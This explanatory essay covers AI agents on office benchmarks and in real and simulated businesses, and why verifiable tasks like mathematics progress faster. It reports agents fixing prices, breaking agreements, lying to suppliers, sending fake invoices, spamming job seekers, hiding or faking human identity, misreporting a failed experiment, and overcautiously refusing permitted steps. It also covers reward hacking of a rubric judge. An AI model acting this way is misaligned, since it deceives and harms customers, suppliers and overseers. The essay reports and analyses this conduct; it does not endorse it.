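A criteria score measures the share of a job done only if every criterion represents the same amount of useful work and someone else could easily do the rest. The law-firm task meets neither condition. Reporting a zero balance earns as much credit as identifying the misplaced fees, although an accountant would consider the fees far more important. To find what the agent missed, a reviewer would have to go through the bills and the addendum, which is much of the original job.

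An average score also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose there are ten tasks with ten criteria each. An agent that meets seven criteria on every task scores 70% but completes none of them. Another agent could get the same score by completing seven tasks and meeting no criteria on the other three.

Real models fall between these extremes. If Fable 5 had an independent 56.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete a task with 14 criteria about once in 3,000 attempts. Its actual rate was almost one in ten, so it must handle some tasks much better than others. A company could benefit from this if it knew in advance which tasks the model handles well. But the low pass^8 scores suggest that the model gets few of those tasks right every time.

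The gap is even wider on longer projects. In AA-Briefcase, a test built by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, agents must use thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files to complete projects that span several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met more criteria than any other model but satisfied all of them on just 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A supervisor needs much longer to check a plausible report for a missing detail than to reject an unusable file.

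Partial credit is still useful for comparing models, because it distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that made no progress. A flawed draft can also save time if checking and fixing it is faster than doing the work from scratch, but a manager cannot judge that from the criteria score alone.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group, judged AI models by the standard it applies to its own employees. In the October version of the test, six models attempted 11 tasks based on Epoch's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

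Epoch graded the AI models' work by the criteria it would use for an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They consider a task ready for automation only at 100%, and say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then wrongly presented those failures as a major finding about what the tested models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

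In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models again, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Judging by the October mistakes, the likely reason is that the standard applies to the finished work, so good coding cannot make up for a badly designed experiment or a misread result.

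Epoch's test is small, and most of its tasks are research or design, so it is only a partial guide to how well AI would handle payroll or purchasing. It also omits at least one task that AI can usually do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

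### Long archives and single answers

Office workers also have to find figures in old documents, and agents are more dependable at this. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests this with 133 questions about decades of US Treasury Bulletins, whose table layouts change over time. About 11% of the questions require data from at least three bulletins, and 22% require an internet search in addition to the bulletins, for example to find a historical exchange rate. 62% of the questions call for analysis beyond basic arithmetic.

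Each question has one unambiguous answer, so there is no partial credit. An agent that finds the right table but reads the wrong column gets the question wrong. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the sources for 100 of the questions. One question it classes as hard relies on the four March bulletins from 1985 to 1988, so an agent could retrieve three of them correctly and still fail.

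Artificial Analysis tests a similar skill with real spreadsheets and reports in AA-AnalystAgent. One question is how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. That is far more consistent than any model was at accounting in July. The model is newer, which explains some of the difference, but the task is also narrower, because finding one figure doesn't require an agent to decide what belongs in the accounts and apply that decision in several later steps.

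### Freelance projects as a comparison

The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit either, but it covers mostly design and media work, such as 3D models, architecture, video and audio, with some data analysis and web applications. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs, using 240 paid freelance projects. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and count a project as automated if the agent's version is at least as good.

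The best agent automated 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The July figure is for Fable 5 and covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the rate would be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. By any of these figures, the success rate rose about sixfold in nine months, but the best agent still failed on more than four in five projects.

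The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which agents do badly. The accounting judge has an easier job because it mostly looks for stated facts and amounts in a written answer.

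Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore cannot predict which jobs an agent will manage in an office with varied work.

### The newest models, and who builds the tests

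Scores on office work are rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, reached 51.4% in November and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. Fable 5.1 came out in September, so Fable gained 20 points in about two months.

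Agents have also improved on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In January, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best model completed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. By September, Mercor (2026) reported a score of 68.6% for Fable 5.1 on the same measure. Mercor had revised the tasks and tools in the meantime, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, 68.6% is far above the 9.5% that the best model achieved on a single attempt at the July accounting tasks. A single-attempt score does not measure how many of the tasks the model would get right every time.

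But agents still score poorly on GDPx, a harder test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November. Its assignments take up to eight hours and cover eleven fields. In the finance assignment, an agent works on the purchase of a snack company and must search about 2,000 files for the facts. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. These results are compatible with the rise in APEX-Agents scores if agents can now handle well-defined professional tasks but still fail at large, disorderly ones.

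Many of the organisations behind these tests have something to sell. Mercor licenses datasets of expert-written tasks, so it benefits when a test reveals a weakness that more expert data might fix. Ramp has an AI product for accountants, called Stack. DualEntry, which sells AI-based accounting software, tested 19 general-purpose models in spring 2026 and found that the best was 77.3% accurate. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* quotes a DualEntry engineer who says a model can score 92% at choosing the account for a bank charge but only 30–40% at writing a full journal entry. That gap fits the other evidence, but DualEntry's explanation, that general models lack the data and tools of specialised products, also helps it sell its software. Epoch AI sells expert calls and research partnerships, which gives it less reason to want any particular result. AI developers benefit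 from high scores, and they choose which ones to publicise when they release a model.

The choice of test can change which model looks best. GDPval is OpenAI's public collection of professional tasks, and Mercor has made its own extended version. Among five models Mercor compares, Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public version, 78.6%, and the highest on Mercor's, 65.3%. Grok 4.6 falls from 86.0% to 61.8%. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tasks, or Mercor's additions may demand different skills. Either way, a company choosing an agent for its accounts would learn more from a trial on its own past records, where it knows the right answers.

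## What happens when AI agents run real business operations?

AI agents can do much of the daily work of a small business, including ordering stock, setting prices and hiring staff. But in the real-money trials of 2026, nearly all the businesses they ran lost money. Agents have done better in some simulations, which are cheaper to repeat but leave out much of what makes a real business difficult to run.

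### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 for the machine. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders from them by email and moves the goods from storage into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

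The designers added problems they had encountered with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or attempt a bait-and-switch, deliveries can arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has to keep following its own plans long after making them.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals with just over $8,000, according to Futurism. In September GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, $15,515. That is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

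The scores exclude the cost of running the model, which is fairly small. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts it at $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, whose score averaged $14,428. Surprisingly, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422, although it was among the best models at professional office tasks that autumn. Andon Labs finds that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy their stock cheaply, either by negotiating or by finding better suppliers.

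*CEO-Bench* (2026) simulates running a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with corporate clients. It cannot directly see how satisfied its customers are, and the effects of a mistake may appear only weeks later, when people cancel their subscriptions. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt. A simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, beat nearly all of them, so the company was possible to run.

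### Price-fixing and false invoices

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. They know their competitors are AI models, but each writes under a human pseudonym. Inc. Russia describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. The others agreed. Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price the next day, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus.

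Opus behaved worse overall. Vending Times reports that it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It once identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later made similar proposals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won.

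Models could score highly without misconduct. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it has the highest balance in the single-machine test. But misconduct does not steadily disappear as models improve. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still deceived suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

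These results may not carry over to real businesses, because the models knew they were in a simulation. They could complain to management, but it only sent an automatic reply and never intervened, so breaking an agreement carried no penalty beyond the other agents' reactions. People also bluff in games without cheating their suppliers at work. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that current models can.

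A trial in September supports his concern. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents got $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. When email providers blocked messages from an agent based on Qwen 3.8, it instead sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Another agent, based on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and sent them spam. None of the seven agents earned anything, and one using Meta's Muse model paused itself for more than 40 hours straight.

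### The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café

Andon Labs began its real-world work with vending machines in offices. Anthropic, which hosted the first one, considered a small office shop a good preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. Claudius, the agent that ran the shop, lost money at first, and Anthropic's staff talked it into steep discounts. Observer reports that the business became profitable after the two companies updated the system and added other agents, including one that acted as chief executive. The business then expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

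By August 2025, AI agents were running seven Andon Labs vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than $14,000 in sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents chose the stock, set the prices and could pay the company's staff to restock the machines. These are the best results agents have had in a real business, but most of the customers were probably sympathetic to the experiment. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tested a similar agent and manipulated it into giving away its stock. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and it went bankrupt.

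Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, is a much larger test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, found contractors on Yelp, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, and explained to an Andon Labs employee that telling them would probably put off good candidates. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

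The shop opened in April 2026. Luna selects the stock, sets prices, tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while people unlock the door, fill the shelves and watch for shoplifters. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes one clerk, Felix Carson, who felt almost as if he were running the store himself alongside an AI "that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores its instructions, for example when checking something in the back would leave the sales floor unattended. In photographs of the floor, Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Carson still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

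Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna told them not to worry. It also posted one worker's salary in a public channel. But in August Luna fired an employee for arriving late, leaving the shop unattended and charging snacks to the store's card.

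In the spring Luna estimated monthly operating costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, which implies a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. When an SFGate reporter visited in September, screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. That $40,000 drop is consistent with Luna's estimate, which implies a loss of $31,500 to $41,500 over five months. Entrepreneur reported in August that the shop was "down $62,000", which does not fit these figures and may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and nobody has run the same shop under a human manager for comparison. But the SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, in a good location, and little worth buying among the stock, which Luna was responsible for choosing.

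The Stockholm café had a busier start under another agent, Mona. It took 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,660) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona made a prioritised list of tasks from the lease, hired two baristas and sold one customer 300 prepaid coffees for $952. A startup paid another $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes these two deals, they made up about 27% of it, and ordinary trade brought in about $3,400. The café's costs for those two weeks are not public, so it is unclear whether it made a profit.

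Most of Mona's mistakes were in routine purchasing. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista came in on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that they would explode. A careful human manager might also miss a deadline, but would probably know what equipment the kitchen had. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it wrote as an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a human priority.

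### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' December trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), AI agents ran online businesses with no employees to correct them. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. The agents had to invent their own products, deliver them within 24 hours and make refunds easy. They were not allowed to contact potential customers uninvited or sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

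Figures from Andon Labs and Faisal give these results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were willing to pay. Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules prohibited such help. Leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all fifteen businesses, so average profit is a poor measure of business skill in this trial.

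Fable was the only model that sold steadily. It took in $338 from two orders for same-day funeral programmes and $316 from reports that builders need for energy-code permits. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the fifteen businesses but also the largest loss, $503. Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others sent to a human. But it promised customers things it did not yet have and entered made-up birth dates on two sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter one.

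### What a 77-hour trial can show

A loss after three days is weak evidence that a business would fail. Fable's five losses add up to $1,013, so it must have spent about $1,711 to earn its $698. All of its sales came through Google Ads, where 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Its eleven sales therefore took roughly 650 clicks. At the human rate, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,650 in revenue, still slightly less than Fable spent.

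The gap in conversion rates is more informative than the loss, though it rests on only eleven sales. With so few, Fable's true rate could be anywhere between about 0.9% and 3%. That whole range is below the human rate of 4%, but the human figure may include established businesses that customers already trust, whereas Fable's businesses were a few days old.

The rules affected the results too. The agents could not write to strangers, which is how many new firms find their first customers. The invoices and spam in the Bottleneck Labs trial show why Andon Labs might forbid this. The 24-hour limit excluded most physical goods that need shipping, and the run-up to Christmas favours some products over others. No human entrepreneurs worked under the same conditions, so we do not know how many would have made a profit.

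MMM-Bench does not count the cost of running the models, which makes the results look better than they were. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 running its seven agents for 72 hours, or $400 each. If the agents in MMM-Bench cost as much, the average loss per business would rise from $183 to nearly $600.

The trial shows that agents can set up an online business, advertise it and deliver something to paying strangers within three days, with little help. Andon Labs concludes that frontier models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The claim that they are getting close is harder to support, because there was no earlier round to compare with. Andon Labs also has a product to promote. All fifteen businesses ran on Pion, its platform for autonomous companies, which it began offering to others in September.

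### AI agents in ordinary companies

Established companies instead give an agent part of an existing process, and people remain responsible for the result. OpenAI's finance department uses ChatGPT and Codex to monitor payments, review contracts, update forecasts and prepare reports, according to *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents* (Crosdale, 2026). OpenAI officials say the tools let the team process five times as many contracts without adding staff, and helped it manage more than 200 interactions with investors during a fundraising event. The accounting firm PwC is now installing similar systems for its clients, in which agents do the work and PwC employees supervise them.

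The contract figure is impressive, but it comes from a company that sells the agents, and it doesn't show how many contracts a person had to correct or how long the checking took. A team might handle five times as many contracts because the agents review them well, or partly because people now read each one less carefully. PwC has reason to keep people checking the agents' work, because in 2025 its competitor Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that contained fabrications by an AI model.

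Fortune (2026) independently reviewed the records of Rick Chorney, who owns a much smaller business. Its annual sales rose from $242,000 to just under $1 million after he added AI agents. The agents helped him prepare quotes faster, and he hired more workers to do the extra jobs. Fortune could confirm the growth but not its cause, since a young firm can grow quickly for many reasons. If Chorney is right about the cause, AI helped by removing a bottleneck, while people still ran the firm and did the work that customers paid for.

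Surveys suggest that AI use at work is common but that large effects on profit are not. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen since the previous survey.

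None of these surveys measures how much work AI does without a person involved. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as a user, and so does a company whose agents review thousands of contracts. The flat McKinsey figure does not prove that AI has little value, because a firm may use the time it saves to improve its service, or pass the savings on to customers. But if agents were already running whole departments unattended, more companies would probably see an effect on their profits.

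AI agents run many single tasks in working companies, such as writing quotes, screening applicants and reviewing contracts, and a person can often check the result before it does any damage. It is much less accurate to say that AI runs whole workflows, in which each step depends on the last. Even the best agents still get only about half marks on AutomationBench, and no model that Hong tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The claim that AI runs whole firms is mostly false. The nearest exceptions are the office vending machines that became profitable, and the agents running those still needed people to fill the machines.

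## Why has AI advanced further in mathematics than in office work?

The leading explanation is that computers can check mathematics but very little office work. A reliable check helps during training, because it shows which of a model's attempts are worth learning from. It also helps when people use the model, because it can identify one correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Office work has other difficulties too, and models do some of it badly even where the answers are easy to check.

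The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier it is to verify a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Verification is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when a check takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, closely tracks their quality and can rank them. A Lean proof meets all of these conditions except the last, since it either passes or fails. A new diet meets hardly any of them, and although anyone can propose one in a moment, testing it takes years.

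Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that to practise a task, an AI must be able to start afresh on each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and have each one scored automatically (quoted in Willison, 2025). But a company closes its books only once a month, and an error may not be found until an audit much later.

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using a score to determine what the model learns from its attempts. When an automatic check produces the score, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. According to Willison (2025), Karpathy considers this method the major new stage that developers added to training in 2025.

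Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe one such run in detail. They work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training tasks, and they trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. Each round worked like this:

1. The model attempted a task eight times, each time in a fresh copy of the same software.
2. Hidden tests scored each attempt by the share of requirements it met. An attempt that broke something that had worked before scored zero.
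3. The training program compared each score with the average of the eight.
4. It adjusted the model to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The direction and strength of the adjustment depend on a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (score − average of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

If one attempt scores 1 and the other seven score 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

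A model therefore learns little from pass-or-fail scores on very hard tasks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts get the same score 66% of the time. With a 1% chance, they do so 92% of the time. Partial credit helps because the training program can rank an attempt that met six of twelve requirements above one that met three.

After one training pass through the tasks, Kimi's success rate on a test of command-line work rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On another coding test, the median failed attempt before training passed 86% of the required checks. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned to finish its work, by covering every requirement and testing its results properly, rather than learning new facts about programming. Accounting agents could benefit from learning the same skills, since they often complete part of a task but miss a crucial requirement.

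In mathematics, the check can be a comparison with a known answer or, for proofs, the Lean program, which *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls "the supreme verifier". Researchers disagree about whether training with such checks creates new ability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which models without this training caught up with the trained versions when both had enough attempts. This suggests that the untrained models could already find the solutions, but only rarely. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues found that their trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 32, though the untrained model might catch up with more. Either way, the training makes a single attempt more likely to succeed, so a check available only during training can still improve later answers that nobody checks.

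### Many attempts with a checker, many steps without one

A developer can also use a checker after training, by having the model make many attempts and keeping one that passes. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success and the checker never errs, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes Lean as a filter for such attempts. A model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but mathematicians need to take seriously only the arguments that pass Lean's check.

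A model that fails in 99% of its attempts at a proof will usually still find one if it can check each attempt and keep trying. Office work often requires a long series of steps with nobody checking along the way, and an error in any step spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job correctly only 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. To complete 95% of such jobs, it would need to get 99.95% of its steps right. But if a checker caught every error and gave the agent one more try at that step, again with a 99% chance of success, the completion rate would rise from 37% to 99%.

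Real attempts are rarely independent, because one model tends to have the same blind spots every time. In late July, Claude tried over 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis without success, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*. If each approach had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of them all failing would have been about 1 in 400. The proof came in November from an approach that Alpöge chose.

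Some of the search takes place inside a single long attempt. Mowshowitz notes that verification took up much of the effort in the records of the model's reasoning for OpenAI's October release. "One prompt to one agent" can therefore include many discarded ideas.

The checker also has to be very accurate. Benchek and colleagues found that the AI judge in their accounting test wrongly marked 28 of 867 unmet criteria as met, or 3.2%. Suppose a checker screened 1,000 whole answers, ten of them correct, and accepted every correct answer and 3.2% of the wrong ones. It would accept about 32 wrong answers along with the ten correct ones, so about three quarters of the accepted answers would be wrong. The judge in the test also had a list of criteria from experts who had already solved the task, which a company doing its own accounts would not have.

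The same reasoning explains the gap between pass@8 and pass^8. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task, it will solve 99.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts and only 0.4% of them all eight times. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 9.5% of single attempts at the accounting tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass@8 would have been 55% and its pass^8 practically zero. The actual figures were 20.1% and 1.9%. On the tasks it solved at least once, Fable succeeded about 47% of the time (9.5 / 20.1). A company with a perfect checker could run eight attempts and get correct answers to a fifth of the tasks, but without a checker it would get consistently correct work on only about one task in fifty.

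### Other explanations for weak office work

Employees know many things that nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late. Hong and colleagues found that models were worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks, which suggests that unwritten knowledge is part of the problem. Missing knowledge of this kind cannot explain the accounting failures, because the designers of those tasks made sure an agent could solve every one from the files provided, and the best models usually found the right files.

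Office documents are also messy. In March 2026, agents with access to the whole archive correctly answered an average of only 34.1% of the single-answer questions in *OfficeQA Pro*. Converting the documents into a structured form raised scores by a relative 16% or so, which would take 34% to about 40%. Agents therefore fail some questions because they misread old tables and scans, but most of the failures remain after conversion.

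The lack of feedback is a more fundamental obstacle. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises her co-author Arvind Narayanan's argument that an agent that books travel, for example, has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and customers may not want the agent to practise on them. Simulations avoid both problems, but only for difficulties their designers thought to include.

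Agents are particularly weak at using software through a screen, where METR measured much shorter time horizons than in mathematics. One reason may be the cost of training tasks. *UI-Mate* (2026) explains that each task needs its own program to check the result, which must reject the software's starting state and accept the finished one. Writing these programs by hand is expensive, so the UI-Mate project automates the work. The agents that failed at accounting, however, had 91 tools for reading files and changing records directly, so weak screen use does not explain their failures.

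Memory is another weakness. Developers usually freeze a model after training, so it has no record of last month's mistake unless it or its software saved one. Luna, the agent in the San Francisco shop, kept asking staff to pick up the same electrical cover. Models can also lose information within a single job. In seven of 74 classified accounting failures, a model worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it.

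Businesses also deal with people who want something from them and can change tactics to get it, whereas a mathematical problem stays the same however many proofs are attempted. Journalists, for example, talked an AI agent running a shop into giving away its stock. An agent that resists one trick may fall for the next, so passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence of how it will do against a determined opponent.

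Finally, developers may have put less effort into training models for office work. According to dsebastien's *AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling*, Karpathy now attributes ability to four factors multiplied together: how verifiable a task is, how much training attention it gets, how well the data cover it and how much money it is worth. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of more training in a simulated customer-support department with over 2,500 customers, orders and other records. One pass of training on 1,000 of the department's tasks raised GLM 4.6's success rate on 150 new tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%, where success meant meeting every criterion.

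This is good evidence that training improves AI's office skills. But the experts also had to write detailed criteria for each task, which means much of the extra effort went into making the work checkable. The two explanations therefore overlap, and office work may lag partly because nobody has yet paid for enough good checks.

Lists of criteria have their own problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge scoring the answers. When the judge was weak, the models learned to exploit its mistakes. A panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit at the start of medical training, and 65% by the end. Training with a stronger judge kept the figure between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges comparing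 whole answers without the list preferred the original model, because the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### Two hard cases: bookkeeping and research mathematics

Accountants have checked one another's records for centuries, but these checks mostly test whether the records agree with each other. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every transaction appears as equal debits and credits, and a computer can instantly confirm that they balance. The fictional law firm's books would still balance with the fees misplaced, because the mistake was in applying a rule rather than in the arithmetic.

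The failures that Benchek and colleagues describe are mostly of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced a hotel's fixed number of room-nights because some rooms were out of order. Two models reported the floor area of a single new lease as the total for a whole business. All of these models had the right documents. The hardest group of tasks, which includes accruals, needs several steps and much judgement.

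The test is built on expert answers, which shows that much of this work can be checked once somebody has done it correctly. Wei makes a similar point about answer keys and software tests, which take effort to prepare but then make checking almost effortless. The leading account therefore needs a qualification. Progress depends on whether an easy and accurate check exists when the model trains or works, not on whether an expert could eventually check the result. Benchek and colleagues expect progress to come mainly from better models, including through training on accounting.

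Research mathematics poses the opposite problem, because it depends on judgements about what to try, such as Alpöge's choice of approach, and no program can check these directly. But a bad choice in mathematics wastes little apart from computing time, and a successful proof shows that the choice was good. A shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock loses money and may never learn what would have sold.

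Proof checkers cannot test some mathematical judgements. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that a model could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, all correct and nearly all pointless. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that a proof checker can confirm a theorem, but experts still have to judge whether it is new, what it explains and whether the paper covers earlier work. Mathematicians criticised the 2026 proofs for missing credit and a lack of understanding, neither of which Lean can detect. The weaknesses are therefore in the parts of mathematics where the checker cannot help. This strongly supports the leading account because it compares different parts of the same field.

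### Does training on checkable tasks help with other work?

The lack of checks in office work would matter much less if such training improved performance on every kind of task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning and found that most gains in mathematics did not transfer to other kinds of task. They then trained the same base model on mathematics in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

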